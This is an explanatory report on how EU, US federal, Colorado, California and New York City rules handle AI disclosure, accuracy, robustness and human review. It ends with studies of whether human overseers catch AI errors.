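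In one of the Commission's examples, an exhibition uses cameras to assign visitors to age groups and puts a visible notice at every entrance. The AI Act requires the organiser to tell visitors that the system is operating, but not why it is used or what else the images are used for. Data protection law does require this information. The notice does not make the system lawful, and a visitor who objects may have to miss the exhibition.

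### Marking synthetic content

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Common techniques include watermarks (patterns hidden in the content) and metadata (information stored with the file). The European Commission also expects providers to make a detection tool available so that people can check for the mark and identify generated content.

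Marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. A detector is reliable if it works under normal conditions, and robust if it still works after common alterations to the content or deliberate attempts to defeat the mark. The guidelines set no minimum detection rate for either property.

A marking scheme could threaten privacy if it recorded who made each image. The Commission therefore wants the mark to show how the content was produced but not who created it. Providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose, and they should delete any other personal data once detection is complete.

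Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, but it does not bind people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post the deepfake on social media. Someone whose former partner posts a fake video of them could therefore rely only on the hidden mark that the tool's provider must still embed, though a visible label would not stop the humiliation anyway.

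For sexual images, the European Union went further than requiring disclosure. From 2 December 2026, providers may not market systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission does not count correcting the spelling, or approving a text without engaging with its substance, as human review. Article 14 is less specific about human oversight.

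Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. The code appeared on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission judged it adequate on 8 July, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission says has separate sections for providers and deployers. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control of AI-generated text, and media companies may use their existing editorial procedures for this.

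Signing the code simplifies supervision but does not give immunity. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory follows the code, and they may reduce a fine if it does. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission expects non-signatories to show that they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the code. According to a recital in the omnibus, following a code creates no legal presumption of compliance.

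The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes from the guidelines that no single marking technique is likely to be enough, though the guidelines allow a provider to use just one if it meets all four requirements.

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reported that one signatory, the AI company Anthropic, had begun marking the output of its Claude models worldwide, so the rule already affects content outside the EU. The number of signatories does not measure how often people check for marks or how many marks survive editing.

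### The public database and model documentation

Article 71 provides for an EU database of Annex III systems, and the public will be able to search most of it. Under Article 49, the provider of the scoring program must register it there before putting it on the market. The entry includes the program's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the instructions for use. A journalist or consumer group could therefore read the accuracy figures that the provider gave the bank.

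The applicant could not use the database to find out whether her bank uses the program, because only public-sector deployers must register their use. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so people whom the police identify by face recognition get less public information than people who apply for loans. Critical infrastructure systems are registered in national registers.

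Providers must also register Annex III systems that they have judged not to be high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed ending this requirement, but legislators kept it after objections from the EU's data protection authorities, according to Paul, Weiss. The public entry must still name the exception the provider relies on, but legislators removed the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must keep a written assessment, which national authorities can request.

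Article 53 governs general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and often form the basis of other companies' products. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model and give this documentation on request to the authorities, mainly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give companies that build on the model a separate account of its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale.

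Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A forum user might learn from the summary that a company had copied the forum, but not whether it had copied that user's posts or whether the model could reproduce them. The summary helps people ask a company about their data under the GDPR.

### Declared accuracy without a minimum

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. It sets no numerical threshold for any of the three. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods but does not have to set thresholds itself. Providers' instructions must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

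A single threshold would hardly suit both a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications, which is a reason not to set a general one. But this flexibility lets the provider choose the metric, and that choice can change how well a system appears to perform.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 50 of them would default. A program refuses 100 people, of whom 40 would have defaulted and 60 would have repaid. It accepts the other 900, including 10 who will default. It has judged 40 + 890 = 930 people correctly, so its accuracy is 93 per cent, even though 60 per cent of the people it refused would have repaid their loans. A program that accepted everyone would be 95 per cent accurate but useless to the bank.

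If a provider declared only the 93 per cent figure, it would be accurate, but refused applicants could learn almost nothing from it about their risk. The error rate among refused applicants would be far more relevant to them, as would separate rates for men and women or for different age groups. Article 15 does not prescribe either figure. Article 13 requires information on performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so much will depend on the technical standards and on how authorities interpret that phrase.

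### Errors, feedback loops and attacks

High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. A robust scoring program might flag an implausible income instead of scoring it. Article 15 mentions technical redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one solution. A bank could have staff assess applications by hand if the program failed.

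Providers of systems that keep learning after they reach the market must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will shape the system's future inputs, which is called a feedback loop. For example, if a scoring program rejects almost all loan applicants from one district, it gets no data on which of them would have repaid. Training it on the few it accepted may then reinforce its original mistake. It is less clear whether the rule covers a program that the provider retrains once a year and releases as a new version, even though the same loop could occur.

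Article 15 also requires systems to resist unauthorised people who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with five kinds of attack or weakness:

- *Data poisoning*: an attacker tampers with the training data so that the system learns something false.
- *Model poisoning*: an attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider uses in training.
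- *Adversarial examples*: an attacker designs an input to make the model err, such as a document with small changes that cause a program to misread it.
- *Confidentiality attacks*: an attacker obtains secret information from the model, such as somebody's training record.
- *Model flaws*: the model has a weakness of its own that an attacker could exploit.

Of the threats Article 15 lists, confidentiality attacks are the most directly related to privacy. They include membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If a model were trained only on the records of people who had missed loan payments, finding that a person's record was included would reveal that they had missed payments. Researchers have measured such leakage in real models, but Article 15 sets no limit on how much a model may leak.

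The other four mainly affect whether the system works correctly, but they can also affect privacy. An attacker who poisoned the training data of a face recognition system could cause false matches, which might lead the police to investigate an innocent person's life. A system can also resist every attack on this list and still invade privacy. If the bank had no right to use the applicant's pharmacy payments, a more robust program would still use them, and do so more reliably.

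The AI Act now refers to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that satisfies that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and legislators repeated it to make it more visible. The provider must still meet the requirements on accuracy and resilience to errors.

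Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not protect everyone whose data might be in a model. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them against attacks and secure them. The AI Act imposes no equivalent duty for smaller general-purpose models unless somebody builds them into a high-risk system.

### What disclosure can achieve

Critics of transparency rules argue that information changes little for people who have no power to act on it. A commuter who sees a notice about age-estimating cameras at the only station in town still has to walk past them. Under Articles 26 and 86, the loan applicant can learn that a program scored her and what drove the decision, but these articles do not let her refuse the scoring, correct her data or demand that a person reconsider. Any such rights she has come from other laws.

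Sandra Wachter, who studies law and technology at the University of Oxford, argued in 2024 that lobbying by technology companies and member states had left the Act too reliant on self-regulation and self-certification, with weak oversight and wide exceptions. For example, the scoring program's provider would choose the accuracy metric, run the tests, write the instructions and then declare that the program complied. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an outside body, and the omnibus did not extend that requirement to credit or hiring.

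A count of the requirements for high-risk systems gives the critics some support. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI classified each by whether it addressed a risk specific to AI, prescribed an organisational process or required a document. Only a minority directly addressed AI risks. One of the others requires the instructions to include the provider's name and contact details.

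The count does not show that the other requirements are useless. It gives a contact address the same weight as protection against data poisoning, and the raters were engineers and researchers who were not judging legal effect. Documents can also protect people who never read them, if they contain something an auditor or a court can test.

Suppose the provider declares 93 per cent accuracy and an auditor finds 80 per cent on the bank's own past loans. Because the provider declared a figure, the auditor can show that the program does not perform as promised, without having to argue about what level was appropriate. The bank could use the same evidence against its supplier, and a regulator could use it to justify a deeper investigation. This is the main argument for disclosure, and it does not depend on the applicant understanding the program.

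Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the EU AI Act nationally, can examine a provider's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Data protection and equality authorities can also obtain documents, but they must now send requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it. The Act gives private litigants no comparable way to obtain this material.

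The applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but the article does not entitle her to compensation or a new decision on her loan. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have allowed courts to order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence to people claiming damages, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

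The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains rules on disclosing evidence and covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, but its recitals state that a privacy infringement does not by itself create liability. If the scoring program exposed the applicant's illness without injuring her or destroying her data, she would have to claim under another law, such as the GDPR.

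## What US federal, state and city rules require

The United States has no general AI statute. A person rejected by an AI system relies on a mix of federal credit and civil rights laws, state consumer and privacy laws and, for some jobs in New York City, a city law. Several of these laws require notice or human review, but very few require a private company to make its system accurate or robust.

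### Federal duties for agencies and lenders

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to manage the risks of AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. It did not require private banks or employers to notify applicants or review decisions. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

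The rules for the government's own use of AI partly survived. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The interests it lists include privacy and access to housing, credit, jobs and public services.

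Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must stop using a system that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

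These duties are closer to the EU's than anything the federal government imposes on private companies generally. But the memorandum no longer requires agencies, as its Biden-era predecessor M-24-10 did, to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision or to let them opt out where practicable. People who do not know that AI was involved have little reason to appeal its output.

Much older law requires private lenders to give applicants a more specific explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the principal reasons. The bank must name the factors that counted against her, such as a short credit history, even if a complex model produced her score. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting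 Act also lets her obtain the report and dispute errors in it. Neither statute entitles her to have a person reconsider her application.

Robustness appears mainly in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern (setting responsibilities), map (working out where a system could cause harm), measure (testing for those harms) and manage (deciding what to do about them). NIST treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable", and places attacks such as data poisoning under "secure and resilient". It lists privacy as a separate characteristic and warns that making a system easier to interpret may sometimes conflict with privacy.

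The framework is voluntary. A bank can ignore it without breaking any federal law, unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

### What Colorado enacted in 2024 and replaced in 2026

Colorado came closest to giving the NIST framework legal force. Its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Deployers would also have needed a risk-management programme, and following NIST's framework would have been one way to show that the programme was reasonable.

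Deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact every year, describing the system's purpose, input data, risk of discrimination and performance metrics. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had to report it to the state's attorney general. People who received an adverse decision would have learned the main reasons, and could have corrected wrong data and appealed to a human reviewer if that was technically feasible.

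These rules never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with misgivings in May 2024, and a year later he joined the attorney general and several members of Congress in asking legislators to delay it. The legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, with a lawsuit pending, Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repealed and replaced the 2024 rules.

The new Act drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes. The table compares the old and new laws.

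| Subject | 2024 Act (never applied) | 2026 Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it; reports to the attorney general | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
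| Assessment | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Before the decision | Notice | Notice |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, with the data used and its sources | Description of the tool's role; details of tool and data on request |
| Correction | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

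The repeal moved the law's protection from before a system does harm to after. The 2024 Act would have required employers to look for bias before anyone complained, while its replacement mostly requires them to respond to people they have already turned down.

The new Act also does not require anyone to test a tool for accuracy or protect it from attack. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's *known* limitations and risks, so a developer that does little testing has little to disclose. Developers must also give notice of updates that are likely to materially change the tool's outputs or performance.

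Health-care organisations covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the Act, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the Act. A lender can use its federal credit notice to satisfy the Act only if the notice also contains what the Act requires.

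### One rejected applicant under Colorado's new law

Suppose a man applies for a dispatcher job at a logistics company in Denver in February 2027. A program bought from a vendor misreads the dates on his CV, records him as having been out of work for three years and scores him 48 out of 100. A recruiter sees the score and rejects him.

The dispatcher's rights depend on whether the program materially influenced the decision. The Act defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. An output materially influences a consequential decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring candidates. His score probably meets this test. If the program had only summarised his CV for the recruiter, the Act would not apply.

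*Before the decision*, the company must give clear and conspicuous notice that it uses such a tool and explain how to find out more. A prominent public notice, such as a link close to the application form, is enough. The company does not have to contact him individually, so he may apply without reading the notice.

Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must send him a plain-language description of the decision and the program's part in it. It must also explain his rights and give him a simple way to request more information. If he asks, he can learn the program's name, version and developer, as well as the types, categories and sources of personal data it used, but only to the extent that the developer has given the company these details. The company may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell him it has done so.

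If he suspects a mistake, he can ask how to obtain his personal data and correct it. He can have the misread dates corrected because they are a factual error, but he can't correct the score because the Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. This exclusion also affects his privacy. If the program had inferred from his address and working hours that he was likely to leave within a year, the company could argue that this was a prediction and leave it unchanged.

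He can then request meaningful human review, which the company must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, such as the CV, and must not default to the program's output. This definition is stricter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in one respect, because it governs what the reviewer does with an individual case.

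The reviewer may see that the applicant was never out of work and still prefer another candidate. The statute does not require the company to keep the vacancy open, so he could also win his review after someone else has started the job.

If the company ignores him, he cannot sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The company must keep relevant records for three years, which would help an investigator. But legislators budgeted only $46,190 for the attorney general's department to implement the Act in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of a full-time post.

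He can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws if he believes the program marked him down because of his age, for example. The court would divide fault between the company and the vendor. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the Act voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to check for bias even though it no longer has a duty to do so.

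### Colorado's draft rules and the dispute over burden

Much of what the dispatcher receives will depend on the attorney general's rules. The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosure, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed proposed rules on 11 August, with comments open until 26 October, and issued a revised interim draft on 6 October.

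The August proposal would have restored an explanation requirement that legislators had left out. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer would comply only if it could explain the principal reasons for the tool's adverse result. An employer whose vendor could not supply those reasons would have to stop using the tool for hiring in Colorado. Seyfarth, another law firm, reported that the proposal would also require human review to be documented and, where feasible, done by someone independent of the original decision.

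Business groups object that the drafts exceed the statute. Crenshaw (2026) makes this case for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The October draft would require deployers to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, and to hand over a person's score on request. It would also presume that deployers know where their vendors got the data. Crenshaw argues that companies with many suppliers cannot trace every source, and that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates.

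Another complaint is that companies would get the final rules shortly before they had to follow them, and that the attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber asked for twelve months to prepare and pointed out that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost.

Consumer groups think the draft rules require too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

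The lack of cost figures, which the Chamber complains about, also limits its own argument, since without them nobody can tell whether the rules are too expensive for what they achieve. The two sides disagree more fundamentally about whether companies must name their data sources or only the categories. Disclosing a category such as "public records" costs a company little, but the dispatcher would need the name of the database to know which record to check. The statute mentions "types, categories, and sources", which gives some support to the attorney general's reading, because the word "sources" would be nearly redundant if naming categories were enough.

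### California's privacy rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, health care and financial services.

They give people three main protections:

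- *Notice before use.* The business must explain why it uses the tool, how the tool works, which categories of personal information affect the output and what rights the person has.
- *Opt-out.* The person can ask the business not to use the tool for the decision.
- *Access.* Afterwards, the person can ask what logic the tool applied to them and how the business used the output.

The opt-out has wide exceptions. A business does not have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. An employer also does not have to offer it for a hiring tool that assesses only a candidate's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This condition makes a tool's accuracy legally relevant, which is unusual in US rules. An employer that has never tested its tool would struggle to show that it qualifies for the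 exception.

California also requires a version of the assessment that Colorado abandoned. A business that uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, so the assessment is explicitly aimed at protecting privacy in particular.

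But fewer organisations have to comply with California's regulations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many automated systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy law is limited in scope. That law applies to for-profit businesses that are large or handle personal information on a large scale. It also exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of the data a bank uses to score a loan. Colorado's Act applies to anyone doing business in the state who deploys a covered tool, with exemptions for particular sectors.

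### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can also find out what kind of data the employer collects, its source and how long the employer keeps it.

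The core of a bias audit is a simple calculation. The auditor works out the selection rate for each group, which is the share of its members whom the tool selects, and divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. The result is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, the rates are 40 and 25 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is

25 ÷ 40 = 0.625.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. It does not have to cover age or disability.

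Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer could publish a figure of 0.625 and keep using the tool without breaching the local law. Legislators relied on publicity and on the risk that a rejected candidate would use the figure in a discrimination case. The audit also doesn't test accuracy, so a program that chose candidates at random would probably score close to 1 for every group, given enough applicants.

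Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones. Auditors and researchers have since examined how many employers comply. The law has limited value for privacy because it gives candidates some information about their data but does not restrict what the employer collects. An auditor also needs to know or estimate each candidate's sex and ethnicity to calculate the ratios.

### How a human reviewer can take a tool outside the rules

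All three laws apply only when a tool has enough influence on a decision. An employer can therefore avoid some or all of the duties by giving people a larger role in the decision, and each law measures that role differently.

| Law | When the law covers a tool | How human involvement can end coverage |
|---|---|---|
| California | It replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | A reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |
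| Colorado | Its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Under the October draft, the deployer shows that someone independently reviewed substantial information |
| New York City | The employer relies on its output alone, weights it above every other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions | The employer gives another factor at least equal weight and does not let the output overrule people |

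Suppose two Californian employers buy the same hiring program. One automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. The other has a recruiter who knows what the score measures, reads each CV alongside it and can advance anyone. Only the first employer's tool counts as ADMT under California's regulations, so only that employer's candidates get notice and access rights. This is true even if the second employer's recruiter nearly always agrees with the score.

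Both employers might be covered in Colorado. A recruiter who takes a score into account is still using it, and the Act includes tools that only recommend or rank. The October draft goes further and presumes material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The second employer could rebut the presumption with evidence recorded at the time, such as the recruiter's notes on each CV. An employer could also rebut it by showing that it consistently applied a hard cut-off, which would presumably help a company that rejects everyone without a required driving licence, whatever their score.

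Crenshaw argues that this presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A careful reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool would trigger it, just as one who approves everything would. In Crenshaw's view, the presumption penalises accuracy and discourages employers from having people review outputs at all.

The objection is right about the trigger, because agreement alone cannot prove that a tool influenced the recruiter. But agreement cannot prove that the recruiter decided independently either, and only the employer has evidence of what the recruiter did. A presumption that the employer can rebut makes the employer responsible for keeping that evidence. If Colorado removed the presumption, an applicant who suspected that the recruiter had simply approved the tool's output would have almost no way to show it.

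Exempting decisions that people really make is reasonable, because if every use of a spreadsheet or a score triggered all the duties, notices would become so common that candidates would ignore them. The exemptions may also lead some employers to hire and train better reviewers. But each employer decides for itself whether its reviewers qualify, and if it decides that they do, it doesn't have to tell candidates about the tool. An employer that wrongly exempts itself is therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that admits it is covered. Green's warning that an organisation can escape a restriction by adding an employee who approves everything also applies here, although the wording of California's test at least excludes such an employee.

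### The attempt to override state laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that different rules in different states slow innovation and that one national standard would be cheaper to follow. The rules do differ, since a national employer using the hiring program above would have to apply three tests to the same software. Opponents reply that Congress has not enacted a national standard, so overriding the states would leave most applicants protected only by older laws that do not address AI directly.

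Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is known as pre-emption. Congress has so far declined to use this power over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, the main attempts at pre-emption have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

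On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order does not cancel any state law, and Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued that the president has no authority to cancel one. The order's reliance on lawsuits and funding conditions is consistent with that view. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

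On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out. EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Federal regulations can sometimes displace state law if Congress has authorised them, but a policy statement does not have the force of a regulation, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court that the state law was pre-empted.

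The most important lawsuit also began as a challenge to the repealed Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, alleging that the 2024 Act violated several parts of the Constitution. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises a central argument against the Act: AI outputs inevitably show disparities between groups, so companies would adjust their systems by demographic group to remove the disparities and avoid liability.

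Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the pause protects companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would file that request, or an amended complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting new legislation or implementing rules.

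Colorado replaced the 2024 Act before any court had ruled on it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was continuing in October and describes enforcement of the new Act as suspended. However, the judge's order concerned the 2024 Act, and it is unclear whether it protects companies from the new one. The argument about demographic adjustment is now much weaker, because the new Act imposes no duty to prevent disparities. A challenger could still object to compelled disclosures, which courts would assess under different constitutional principles.

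In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revision that would also preserve state laws more protective than the bill. The bill had not become law by early December, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

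On that wording, most of the rules that matter to the dispatcher would survive, because they apply to the company that rejected him. Colorado's documentation duties for developers are less certain to survive. If courts treated them as a form of risk transparency and Trahan's revision failed, the vendor might no longer have to tell the company about the program's limitations or its data. The company would still have to give him an explanation, but the Act requires it to include details of the tool and its data only if the vendor has supplied them.

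## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors, bias and privacy leaks

An overseer who has the power to correct a wrong output can also overturn a right one. Take an invented example. A bank's scoring program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The loan officer catches 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones. The number of errors left is

(100 − 40) + 45 = 105,

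so the bank makes five more mistakes with the officer than it would without.

The officer's *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer corrects, here 40 ÷ 100 = 40 per cent. The *false override rate* is the share of right recommendations that the officer overturns, here 45 ÷ 900 = 5 per cent. Because the program makes nine right recommendations for every wrong one, the officer reduces the total number of errors only if the detection rate is more than nine times the false override rate. This is harder with a more accurate program. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same officer would correct 4 of them and overturn about 50 right ones, raising the number of errors from 10 to about 56.

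This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, but some are often worse than others. Nobody can take back an email that reveals a medical record, while holding back a harmless email wastes only a few minutes. Where privacy is at stake, it may be worth accepting many false overrides to catch a few more leaks.

### Wrong advice in medical tests

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, according to a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer refuses a good applicant because of a bad score. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged payslip.

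Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, measured how often wrong AI advice misled 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals. Each clinician examined the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, with a 14-day break between rounds. The round without AI showed what each clinician would have concluded alone.

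With the AI's help, the clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these mistakes (45.5 per cent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. That percentage doesn't measure the AI's overall effect, because the AI also corrected 833 readings that the clinicians had got wrong alone. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues report enough detail to calculate both rates. The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of readings. In those cases, clinicians who could see its diagnosis reached the right one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when they could not see it. Automation bias therefore lowered their accuracy on these readings by about ten percentage points. They overturned fewer than 1 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses. Across all readings, clinicians who could see the AI's diagnosis were more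 accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone.

The AI misled clinicians at every level of expertise, even though the researchers had shown them examples of its errors before the test and told them not to rely on it completely. In interviews afterwards, they all denied that it had misled them. They had the general awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for, but could not see the bias in their own work.

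The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

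The researchers wrote those suggestions themselves and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. The knee clinicians used a working system that displayed its confidence in each diagnosis. The two results are compatible if people detect errors better when they can tell which outputs are doubtful, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

### When people and AI together beat either alone

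The knee trial had an unusually good outcome. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and the losses were clearest on tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two improved performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened it when the AI was better.

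Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the deficit was not consistent across years. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same three researchers then built a review that AI agents update automatically, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on far less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

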